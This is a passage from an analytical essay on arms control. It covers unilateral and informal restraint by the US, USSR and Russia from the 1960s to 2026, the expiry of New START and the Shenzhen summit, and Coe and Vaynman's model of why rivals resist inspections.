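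Leaders have seldom used GRIT. Only three of Bunn and Holloway's nine cases resemble it, while five were conditional offers. Conditional offers leave a leader less open to the charge of giving something for nothing. Private talks seem to have preceded all the successful conditional measures of the 1960s, so the initiator usually had some idea of how the other side would respond.

One of the three GRIT-like cases failed badly. Between 1953 and 1961 Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda and as a step forced on him by a weak economy, and did nothing in return. Khrushchev had made the cuts easier to dismiss by boasting about his missiles and telling the West that communism would bury capitalism. He abandoned the latest round of cuts in 1961 as the Berlin crisis worsened and President Kennedy increased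 American forces.

### Kennedy's step in 1963

In March 1962, still angry that the Soviet Union had resumed testing, Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. He came close to offering one in a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. But he had limited the pledge to tests that the United States could detect on its own, since aircraft could collect their debris without entering Soviet territory.

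Khrushchev had long rejected a partial ban but now accepted one in principle. Negotiators in Moscow finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July, after less than two weeks of talks. It did not cover underground tests, for which the old dispute over inspections remained unresolved.

Kennedy's speech also urged Americans to reconsider their view of the Soviet Union, much as Osgood would have advised. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later treated the months that followed as a test of this kind of strategy. But the speech deserves only part of the credit for the treaty that followed. The negotiators could draw on earlier talks, including a Western draft of a partial ban from 1962. Both countries had last tested in the atmosphere that year, so Kennedy was giving up tests he was not then conducting. His pledge probably worked mainly by convincing Khrushchev that he could get a treaty.

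The test ban outlasted the unsigned gestures of 1963 and 1964, as Bunn observed. Washington and Moscow had privately agreed to restrain their military budgets and cut production, or planned production, of nuclear material for weapons. They also withdrew some 14,000 American and 20,000 Soviet troops from Germany. This cooperation faded after Khrushchev lost power in October 1964 and the Vietnam War escalated. The test ban's legal form may have helped it last, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Atmospheric tests were easy to detect, and both countries could keep testing underground, whereas a government that feels threatened has an obvious reason to raise its military budget again.

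The United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other's satellites, and this restraint lasted with little bargaining. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, but it had little basis for objecting to American satellites over its territory because it had sent the first satellite over other countries. The ABM Treaty later made part of this restraint law by forbidding interference with satellites used for verification.

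### Biological weapons and a convention without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of American stocks and restricted research to defence. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, poisons produced by living things. American officials thought biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that biological weapons would give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten the United States, so Washington had an interest in discouraging everyone from having them.

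The Soviet Union had wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it accepted a separate ban on biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

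The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From about 1973 an organisation called Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian work, developed weapons from diseases such as plague and smallpox. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

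Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons did not produce Soviet restraint, and neither did the treaty that followed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet weapons program Biopreparat, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating as well. If his colleagues thought the same, the renunciation had not convinced them that the United States had given up its weapons. Inspections might have helped both sides, but the equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons, so inspectors could not always have told which a site was producing.

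The United States lost less from the secret Soviet programme than it might seem, because it had given up weapons it did not want and still did not want them after discovering the programme. The convention also helped somewhat once the programme was exposed, because American and British officials could accuse Moscow of breaking a specific legal promise. In September 1992 Russia agreed to allow visits to suspected sites, but the visits stopped after a few years, and foreign inspectors never saw the main military laboratories.

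### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

Mikhail Gorbachev revived something like Osgood's plan in December 1988. He told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, whether or not anyone responded. These withdrawals went beyond the most far-reaching proposal NATO had made in 14 years of fruitless talks. NATO gave up a planned short-range nuclear missile and made other concessions, but senior Soviet officers complained that it had not done enough. Many who thought Gorbachev had given too much away supported the coup against him in August 1991.

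The failed coup of August 1991 left Moscow weaker and raised the question of who would control thousands of short-range nuclear weapons across the Soviet republics. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads from around the world and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships. It would dismantle more than 3,000 weapons and store more than 1,000 others. It kept several hundred bombs for aircraft in Europe. Bush also took long-range bombers off alert. He invited Gorbachev to respond but did not require it.

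Gorbachev answered on 5 October with broader cuts, expected to affect more than 10,000 weapons. He promised to withdraw short-range weapons to central bases, dismantle many of them, and take bombers and about 500 ICBMs off alert. In late January 1992 Bush cancelled or curtailed several long-range weapons programmes. The next day Yeltsin, now president of an independent Russia, confirmed Gorbachev's promises and added some of his own. Russia would eliminate all its warheads for short-range ground-launched weapons, half of those for air defence and short-range aircraft, and a third of those for naval weapons. By May the last short-range weapons had left Ukraine, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawal was complete.

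No arms-control treaty moved as fast. The first START treaty took almost a decade to negotiate and another three and a half years to come into force, Richard Sokolsky notes (Strategic Forum, 2001). But part of the Soviet withdrawal would have happened anyway. Moscow had already begun to remove weapons from the outlying republics before Bush spoke, and it had good reason to keep them away from breakaway governments. Bush's announcement probably had more effect on the size of the cuts and on whether Soviet commanders could accept them without seeming to disarm alone.

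Russia and the United States never agreed on how many weapons there were at the start, or on how to verify that the other had destroyed its share. By 1998 they were reportedly dismantling 1,500 to 2,000 warheads a year, according to Bunn and Holloway, who warned that the lack of verification could make such measures harder to defend politically.

In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a senior American official, said that Russia had not fully kept Yeltsin's promises on short-range nuclear weapons. The Russian foreign ministry objected that these had been gestures of goodwill rather than obligations. Later American governments repeated the charge, particularly over warheads for ground-launched missiles. American estimates still put Russia's stockpile at between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range warheads, far fewer than the Soviet Union had in 1991 but many more than the United States has. Without an agreed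 starting figure, nobody outside Russia can say how much of Yeltsin's promise it fulfilled.

### Anti-satellite tests

In 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, and the Soviet Union stopped testing them. The Reagan administration responded two years later by shooting down an American satellite in a test. In 1986 Congress cut off money for such tests as long as the Soviet Union continued to refrain from them, and it kept similar restrictions until 1995. A legislature can evidently reciprocate a rival's restraint even when the president doesn't want to.

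In April 2022 the United States became the first country to promise not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground. A Russian test five months earlier had left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris in orbit. In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a United Nations General Assembly resolution supporting the idea, while Russia and China voted against it. Several dozen countries have made the same pledge. The United States gave up very little, because the pledge still allows countries to possess the missiles and to conduct tests that deliberately miss their target.

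### Nuclear testing since 1990

Gorbachev began his first test moratorium in August 1985 and ended it after about 18 months because the United States had not joined. His second, announced in October 1991, a year after the last Soviet test, was far more successful. The US Congress voted in 1992 to restrict American tests and to end them by October 1996 unless another country tested after that. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then declined to pay for the few safety tests that the weapons laboratories wanted, and President Clinton kept the moratorium in place. Britain also stopped because it tested in Nevada. France and China continued testing until 1996.

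The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, but it will come into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine have not, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Nevertheless, countries have conducted fewer than a dozen nuclear tests in three decades, after more than 2,000 in the previous five decades.

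Informal restraint deserves only part of the credit for this. Negotiation produced the treaty's worldwide network of sensors, which is already operating. Bunn and Holloway also point out that a country that has signed a treaty and still intends to ratify it has a legal duty not to defeat its purpose in the meantime. Self-interest matters too. The United States conducted more than half of all the tests ever held, so it has the most to lose if other countries start learning from new ones. Specialists interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that full American tests would lead other countries to test and give them a chance to catch up.

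The main argument now is over very small explosions. The CTBT forbids any nuclear explosion but doesn't define one. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), says the five main nuclear powers all understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. By that standard, the secret Los Alamos experiments of 1960 and 1961 would be violations. Experiments with nuclear material that stop short of such a reaction are allowed, but from a distance they can look much like a very small test.

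Washington has questioned Russian and Chinese conduct since 2019. In early 2026 it accused China of conducting a very low-yield nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. China and Russia deny testing, and Kimball says the seismic data on the 2020 event are inconclusive. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, says its sensors can detect even a relatively small nuclear weapons explosion anywhere, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Kimball thinks they might miss a very low-yield one. Both could be right, since a test big enough to prove a new bomb works is much easier to detect than one that releases almost no energy.

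A tester can also set off a bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the seismic waves. In 2026 the United States imitated this with conventional explosives in Nevada, in an experiment meant to help it recognise the kind of secret testing it accuses China of (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Countries could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site if the treaty were in force, but the moratoria give them no such right.

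In October 2025, President Trump responded to the alleged Russian and Chinese tests by ordering American testing "on an equal basis". In their podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) noted that some people took him to mean nuclear explosions and others missile flights, and that later statements by his vice president and defence secretary didn't settle the matter. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said his country would resume testing only if the United States did so first. Schelling described the same sort of conditional restraint in 1960. Its weakness is still that a government which believes its rival has already tested in secret can claim that it is only following.

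The United States had not openly resumed nuclear test explosions by late 2026. In October, the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the full text of their declaration does not mention testing (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). They set no date for the dialogue, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with their decisions (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

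### Why some cases moved so quickly

In the quickest successes, in 1963 and 1991, each president could act on his own authority. He began with a step that he could reverse if the rival did nothing, and that gave up little his own side still needed. The rival also had its own reasons to respond. In 1991 both governments feared losing control of the same weapons, which made this case about as close to a stag hunt as any in the nuclear record. Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's 1985 test moratorium were also quick to announce, but the American government of the day did not want what they offered.

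Restraint is easier to start when the first mover cares little about the weapon, but this also limits what restraint can achieve. No government in these cases unilaterally gave up a weapon it considered essential and persuaded a hostile rival to do the same. Gorbachev came closest with his troop cuts, which hurt him politically at home.

The 1991 cuts to short-range nuclear weapons were fast partly because nobody defined the weapons or agreed on how many each side had. That work took up most of the negotiators' time on the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, but the definitions and figures later proved very useful for planning and further talks. Leaving it out seemed harmless in 1991, and Sokolsky was still recommending more unsigned cuts ten years later. He argued that Russia was too poor to cheat on a dangerous scale. He predicted that it would be unable to sustain even 1,500 deployed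 long-range warheads over the next 10 to 15 years, but Russia declared 1,796 in September 2016.

Sokolsky acknowledged that governments can abandon informal understandings more easily than treaties, and he hoped to make some of the cuts binding later if necessary. Bunn and Holloway also recommended starting with informal steps and adding a treaty when the legislatures were ready. This sequence worked in 1963, when the treaty followed within weeks. Washington and Moscow never agreed on a treaty for short-range nuclear weapons, and by the time the United States wanted to know what Russia still had, Russia had much less reason to disclose it.

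## What happens when a treaty lapses or a handshake replaces it?

In 2002 President George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin turned an informal understanding into a treaty. In February 2026 the United States and Russia let a later treaty, New START, expire with at most an informal understanding to replace it. Both episodes involved the same two states and much the same weapons, but the comparison is imperfect because relations were far worse the second time.

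### The handshake that became a treaty

On 13 November 2001, with Putin beside him at the White House, Bush announced that the United States would cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years. The country then had about 6,000 under the counting rules of the first START treaty. Bush had not negotiated the figure with Moscow. He told reporters that he had looked Putin in the eye and shaken his hand, and that he would put the promise on paper if necessary.

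Bush held that Russia was no longer an enemy and that friendly countries do not haggle over the size of each other's arsenals. The length of the START talks was another reason to avoid a treaty. His defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, wanted to store many of the withdrawn warheads in case the world became more dangerous, and a treaty might have obliged the United States to destroy them. Rumsfeld later told the Senate that the United States would have made the cuts whatever Russia did.

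Putin said at the same press conference that he wanted a treaty with verification. Russia could not afford to replace its ageing missiles one for one, so its arsenal was going to shrink anyway, and he wanted the American arsenal to shrink with it and stay smaller. The handshake bound only Bush, and a later president could bring the warheads back out of storage. A treaty would also confirm Russia's standing as the other nuclear superpower, which probably mattered more after Bush announced in December that he was leaving the ABM Treaty. In Washington, Secretary of State Colin Powell also favoured a binding document, and Senators Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms insisted that any significant agreement come before the Senate as a treaty.

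In the Moscow Treaty, signed on 24 May 2002, Bush agreed to Putin's request for a formal treaty, but Putin gave way on almost everything else. The treaty is only about 500 words long. It required each country to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads by 31 December 2012. Each could choose its own mix of weapons, store whatever it removed and leave on three months' notice. The treaty did not define a warhead, set interim targets or provide for inspections. It was due to expire on the day of its deadline, so strictly speaking the limit would have applied for one day.

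The 2002 Moscow Treaty added very little to the cuts Bush had already announced. The United States got below 2,200 deployed strategic warheads in 2009, more than three years early, and according to Rumsfeld it would have done so without the treaty. The treaty did add a fixed date and a commission to discuss progress. The Senate approved it 95 to 0, which would have made it awkward for a later president to reverse the cuts before 2012. The talks took only about six months.

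The Moscow Treaty's more serious weakness was that it relied on START's inspectors for information. START counted warheads differently and was due to expire in December 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty's deadline. When it did, neither country could inspect the other's forces for fourteen months. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised to keep to the spirit of the old treaty, and nobody has shown that either side took advantage of the gap. But their negotiators were already finishing a replacement, so cheating would have gained little and put the new treaty at risk.

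### What New START provided

The replacement, New START, came into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers, deployed or not. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the launcher limit was meant to prevent breakout, since a country with many empty launchers could quickly fill them. Each missile counted as the number of warheads it carried, but each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry.

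The two governments exchanged figures twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed their weapons. They sent more than 25,000 of these notifications over the life of the treaty, according to Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists in NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026). Each could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened its front end so the inspectors could count the covered warheads inside. Giving a false figure for any missile was risky because the hosts did not know which one the inspectors would choose.

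The limits probably made some difference to Russia's forces. Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads when the treaty began, already below the limit. By September 2016 it had almost 1,800. The treaty gave both countries until 5 February 2018 to comply, and on that day Russia declared 1,444. The timing suggests the deadline mattered, although Russia was also retiring old missiles, so some of those warheads would have been removed anyway.

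### The information went first

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine, and that future talks would have to cover British and French weapons. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded by withholding its own. Both countries said they were still keeping to the treaty's numerical limits.

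| Period | Limits | Inspections | Data exchanges and notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 to March 2020 | Binding | Yes | Yes |
| March 2020 to February 2023 | Binding | No | Yes |
| February 2023 to February 2026 | Russia suspended the treaty but promised to observe them | No | No |
| Since February 2026 | None | No | No |

Most of the information was therefore gone three years before the treaty expired. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) similarly describes the treaty's verification system as largely dormant since 2023. Expiry ended the legal limits and the possibility that Russia would reverse its suspension and let inspectors back in.

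The suspension soon made it harder to judge compliance. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The US State Department later said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2024. It was highly confident that Russia had not gone far over, but thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit for part of the year. Without inspectors, American intelligence could evidently rule out a large violation but not a small one. An excess of a few dozen warheads would have had no military importance, but it could still have led to accusations.

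### An offer without an answer

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The two countries had already used the treaty's one permitted extension, so he was proposing parallel political promises without verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea. According to TASS's *All questions on New START should be addressed to US* (2026), Moscow never received an official reply.

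When New START expired on 5 February 2026, Trump wrote that it was badly negotiated, that Russia was "grossly" violating it, and that American experts should work on a better treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, said that extending it would not have helped the United States even if the law had allowed an extension. He objected that the treaty left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, defended the decision not to extend the treaty and quoted Secretary of State Marco Rubio's argument that Russia had stopped implementing it in 2023, so the United States would have been binding itself unilaterally.

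Rubio's argument is fair about inspections and data, which Russia had withdrawn. It is weaker about the limits, because Putin's offer depended on American reciprocity and the State Department had not found that Russia exceeded them on a large scale. The objection about China is stronger. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) cites a Pentagon projection that China will have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. An American government that wanted more weapons to deter both Russia and China had a reason to refuse a long-term cap, but less reason to refuse a one-year cap, since much of the build-up would take longer than a year and preparations could have continued in the meantime.

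### Was there a handshake?

On the day the treaty expired, the news site Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators had discussed continuing to observe its limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Axios added that neither president had agreed to this. Discussing the report two days later in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), Lewis said that Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner seemed to have reached a handshake agreement with the Russians in Abu Dhabi that both countries would stay within the limits for six months while they began to talk about a new treaty.

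Public statements conflicted. Christopher Yeaw, a senior American official, said that Washington had rejected Putin's offer. Just before the treaty expired, the Russian foreign ministry said that Russia no longer considered itself bound, but a week later Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. Free Malaysia Today's *Russia says will stick to nuclear weapons limits if US does* (2026) called this backtracking. Lavrov described the policy as a moratorium that Putin had declared, and did not claim to have a deal.

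Russian reporting was no clearer six months later. In August, Kommersant's *Россия соблюдает условия ДСНВ даже полгода спустя истечения срока действия ДСНВ* (2026) reported both that Washington had shown no interest in keeping the limits and that the two countries had agreed in February to observe them for at least six months. By October, Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reported that they had no treaty, no unspoken understanding and no talks under way.

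Some of these accounts may be compatible. The envoys could have reached an understanding that neither president endorsed, and Moscow could then truthfully say that it had received no official answer. Nobody has published a text or a joint statement that would settle the matter. If there was a handshake agreement, its six months ended in early August, and neither government announced its renewal or its end.

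In 2001 Bush publicly announced a figure and a timeframe, so everyone at least knew what he had promised. His father and Gorbachev had done much the same with their nuclear initiatives in 1991. If the 2026 handshake existed, a Russian planner could not have been sure that the Pentagon was following it, or that the two sides meant the same thing by a deployed warhead. Lewis thought that without agreed definitions or verification Russia could do basically whatever it wanted, and he suspected the United States could too.

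### What each side has done with its forces

Neither country is known to have gone well above the old limits since February. Most ways of adding warheads are slow, so this is weaker evidence of restraint than it might seem. The table uses estimates from the Federation of American Scientists, with the Russian timings taken from *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

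| Force | Warheads it could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| American bombers | Up to 800 | Days or weeks |
| American submarines | 400 to 500, or 800 to 900 at the very most | Many months |
| American ICBMs | Up to 400 | Probably years |
| Russian bombers | Hundreds | Hours or days |
| Russian submarines | 200 to 300 | Months |
| Russian ICBMs | About 400 | Several years |

Bombers are the exception, but both countries normally keep their bomber weapons in storage because loading them exposes them to accidents and theft. Submarines have to return to port to take on more warheads, and they return in rotation. Filling every missile would also leave commanders with fewer options, since they could not fire one without using all its warheads. So a government could have decided on 5 February to expand its arsenal and still have made little progress by November.

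The American side showed a few signs of movement. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported on 10 February that the US Navy had begun putting more ICBMs onto some submarines. Submarines do not carry ICBMs, so the report presumably meant submarine-launched missiles or their warheads. The navy had disabled four launch tubes on each of its missile submarines to comply with New START. Congress had provided $62 million to convert them back, but only for work after 1 March, and the Federation of American Scientists expected the conversion to take at least several months. If Semafor's report was right, the navy had probably only just started, or was adding warheads to missiles already aboard.

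Some loading would have stayed within the old limits. When the United States last published its figures, in May 2023, it had 1,419 deployed warheads, 131 below the limit. In July 2026 the Russian envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, complained that the United States was ready to use its reserve of stored warheads and to convert some aircraft back to a nuclear role, but said it was not yet talking about directly increasing its warheads (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*). Gatilov had good reason to accuse the United States of exceeding the limits if he had evidence that it had, so the lack of such an accusation slightly strengthens the case that it hadn't.

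Kristensen and colleagues judged in March 2026 that Russia appeared to be below New START's limits, and described its modernisation as badly delayed. In May, Russia carried out the first known successful flight of its new Sarmat ICBM since 2022. New START would have allowed that test, since it limited the number of weapons and let both countries replace old ones.

These outside estimates are too imprecise to show whether Russia is complying. Kristensen and colleagues put about 892 warheads on Russia's land-based missiles and 704 on its submarines, a total of 1,596. That is 46 more than New START allowed, even before adding one warhead for each bomber. They still conclude that Russia appears to be within the limits, presumably because such an estimate can easily be wrong by 3 per cent. They used to start from the totals Russia declared and work out how many warheads were on each type of missile.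 They expect to become less confident as the last declaration, now four years old, ages.

The governments know more than that but face a similar difficulty. As in the SALT years, their satellites can count launchers but not warheads. Lavrov's promise lasts only while the United States stays within the limits, and Russia can no longer check the American warhead count directly. Höller (2026), in *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says*, calls reliance on intelligence alone a fragile foundation. The main danger may be that one side mistakenly believes the other has already exceeded the limits, the kind of error that starts a cycle of retaliation in tit-for-tat.

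### What Manzo expected in 2019

Vince Manzo examined this situation seven years before it arose, in *Nuclear Arms Control Without a Treaty?* (2019), a study for the American research organisation CNA. He expected both governments to spend more on intelligence and learn less from it. The United States would have to divert satellites and analysts from other targets to watch Russian missiles. Each side would be less sure how many warheads the other had and more likely to plan for the worst.

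He also thought that both would have logical reasons to add weapons. Each could deploy hundreds more warheads. The balance would change little if both did, which seems to favor restraint, but a government that could not tell whether its rival was adding warheads might add some of its own as insurance. Losing the treaty's information would make this more tempting.

Manzo's forecast about information has proved accurate so far, although this happened with the suspension in 2023, before the treaty expired. The evidence on worst-case planning is less clear. In late 2023, after Russia's suspension but while the limits were still in force, a bipartisan congressional commission recommended options for a larger American arsenal, citing concerns about China as well as Russia. Nobody has yet seen the rapid increase in deployed warheads that Manzo thought possible, but he was writing about the mid-to-late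 2020s and beyond, so nine months without one does not prove him wrong.

Manzo thought some restraint could survive the loss of the treaty. He proposed that each government promise to stay at New START's levels if the other did, which is very close to what Putin offered in 2025. He also wanted the two countries to keep exchanging figures twice a year, give notice before changing them, and agree not to hide their forces from each other's satellites.

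One of Manzo's ideas was to inspect missiles by satellite instead of sending inspectors. A government would choose one missile from a list of those deployed at a rival's base. The rival would then open the missile's front end, cover the individual warheads and leave them where a satellite could photograph them. Manzo called such measures imperfect substitutes for the treaty, but they would have given some information about warhead numbers, which Putin's offer did not. Neither government has adopted any of them. A few older arrangements survive, such as a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, and the two countries restored high-level military contacts in February, but none of these limits weapons or reveals how many there are.

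Manzo thought the United States could safely stay at New START's levels even if Russia refused mutual restraint. Hundreds of extra Russian warheads would not help Russia find American submarines at sea, so the United States could still retaliate. That makes it hard to argue that Russia alone would have made a one-year cap dangerous. His analysis is a weaker guide to how many weapons the United States needs against Russia and China together, because China's arsenal has grown a great deal since 2019.

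He also warned that the end of New START might encourage China to expand its forces further. China began its current build-up years before the treaty expired, so the expiry cannot have caused it. It is too early to say whether the expiry will accelerate the build-up.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first time the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers had all sat down together. Only one of the four points in their joint declaration concerns nuclear weapons. In it, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no date for it. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* pointed out that the declaration set no negotiating format and committed no one to a new treaty. The declaration also does not limit any weapon, require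 the three countries to exchange data, or mention New START's old ceilings.

Ronald Reagan used the sentence about nuclear war in 1984, and he and Gorbachev adopted it at Geneva in November 1985. They signed the INF Treaty two years later. But American and Soviet delegations were already negotiating in 1985, and the Geneva statement gave them specific aims, including 50 per cent cuts in nuclear arms and an interim agreement on missiles in Europe. The three leaders at Shenzhen gave their officials no comparable instructions.

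The declaration of January 2022 is a closer and less encouraging precedent. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States used the same sentence then. TASS's *Совместное заявление лидеров стран ядерной "пятерки" о недопущении войны. Полный текст* records that they also stressed the importance of complying with their arms-control agreements and said their nuclear weapons were not aimed at one another. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and suspended New START the following year.

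The Shenzhen summit may still produce results. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that Xi proposed regular high-level meetings and a crisis communication channel for the three powers. They could agree to both without settling how many weapons each should have, which remains a serious obstacle. China has more than 600 warheads and wants the United States and Russia, with over 5,000 each, to make large cuts before it accepts limits, but Trump wants China in the next treaty. The Korea Times reported that the three countries would continue to coordinate at working level.

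The most specific restraint still on offer is therefore Putin's 2025 promise, which covers only one year and runs out on 5 February. He said he would consider in 2027 whether to continue it.

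## When can rivals monitor each other well enough to agree?

Since New START's inspections stopped, neither the United States nor Russia has been able to count the warheads on the other's missiles. Lack of access often hinders agreement, which is odd, because a government that isn't cheating could prove it by letting inspectors in. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, slow detection undermined restraint, and more inspectors would have shortened the delay.

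The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could save some of that by agreeing not to arm against each other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals are reluctant to admit enough inspectors to monitor such agreements because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons can also learn things that would be useful in a war. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

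### Too little inspection and too much

In the model, one state might arm and the other might monitor it. Each year the first state can spend money trying to build a new weapon. If it succeeds, it would do better in a conflict, so it can demand more from its rival. The rival can tolerate this or respond with something costly, such as sanctions, a war or its own build-up. Both could save money through a deal in which the first state doesn't arm and the second gives it slightly more than it would win with its present strength.

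The deal will hold only if the first state would lose more by being caught than it expects to gain by cheating. If it stays closed to inspectors, the condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here τ is the yearly chance that the rival detects the first state's attempt to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds that year, and k is its cost. S is the total that a deal saves the two states. W is what the first state could expect from a conflict once armed, V is what it gets if its rival punishes it, and δ is the weight both states put on next year compared with this one. The right-hand side is larger for weapons that are quick to build or would greatly change the balance of power, so these weapons need closer monitoring. A ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred because a few hidden bombs change the balance more when the rival has none.

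Inspectors raise the chance of detecting cheating, but they may also show the monitoring state how to win a conflict, giving it more reason to abandon the deal and attack. A larger share of the benefits could keep it satisfied, but that might leave the monitored state so little that it would rather expel the inspectors and arm openly.

This can rule out every level of inspection, as an illustrative example shows. Suppose the dispute is worth 10 a year, or 100 over time with δ at 0.9. In a conflict the monitoring state would get 60 and the monitored state 36, with 4 lost. A new weapon would raise the monitored state's payoff from 36 to 66. Trying to build it costs 1 a year and has a 10 per cent chance of success. The condition above then requires a 41 per cent chance of detection, but satellites and spies provide only 10 per cent. Inspections can make up the difference, but they also shift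 some of the expected value of a conflict from the monitored state to its rival.

| Trade-off | Value shifted by each extra ten points of detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection the deal can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.3 | 44% | 80% |
| Severe | 1 | 53% | 31% |

In the mild case, the two states can reach an agreement at any level of detection between 44 and 80 per cent, but in the severe case no level allows one. Inspections also raise the level of detection needed, because weakening a state gives it more to gain by arming.

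In this model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether the inspected state was complying, however tempting the weapon. With perfect detection, a state that cheated would get no head start, so the monitoring state would be no worse off than without a deal. Distrust alone therefore can't explain why rivals fail to agree.

The model does not require a signed agreement. If satellites can monitor well enough, the two states could restrain themselves tacitly, so a treaty matters more when they need inspectors.

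Coe and Vaynman expect rivals to limit a weapon if and only if each can monitor the other well enough from outside or through inspections that both consider safe. It would count against this prediction if governments rejected inspections they privately thought harmless, or left a weapon unlimited even though it was easy to watch. The superpowers seem to have done the second with MIRV tests, which they left unrestricted in 1972, apparently because the United States wanted to keep its lead. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. That is true if the rival can offer enough in return, but Washington and Moscow often found such trades hard to make.

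### Saddam's palaces

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sent inspectors to check. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States invaded in 2003 believing the programmes had continued.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, explain why Iraq did not give inspectors full access. American intelligence had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the war, and most of the biological programme came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to be able to go almost anywhere, including Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work.

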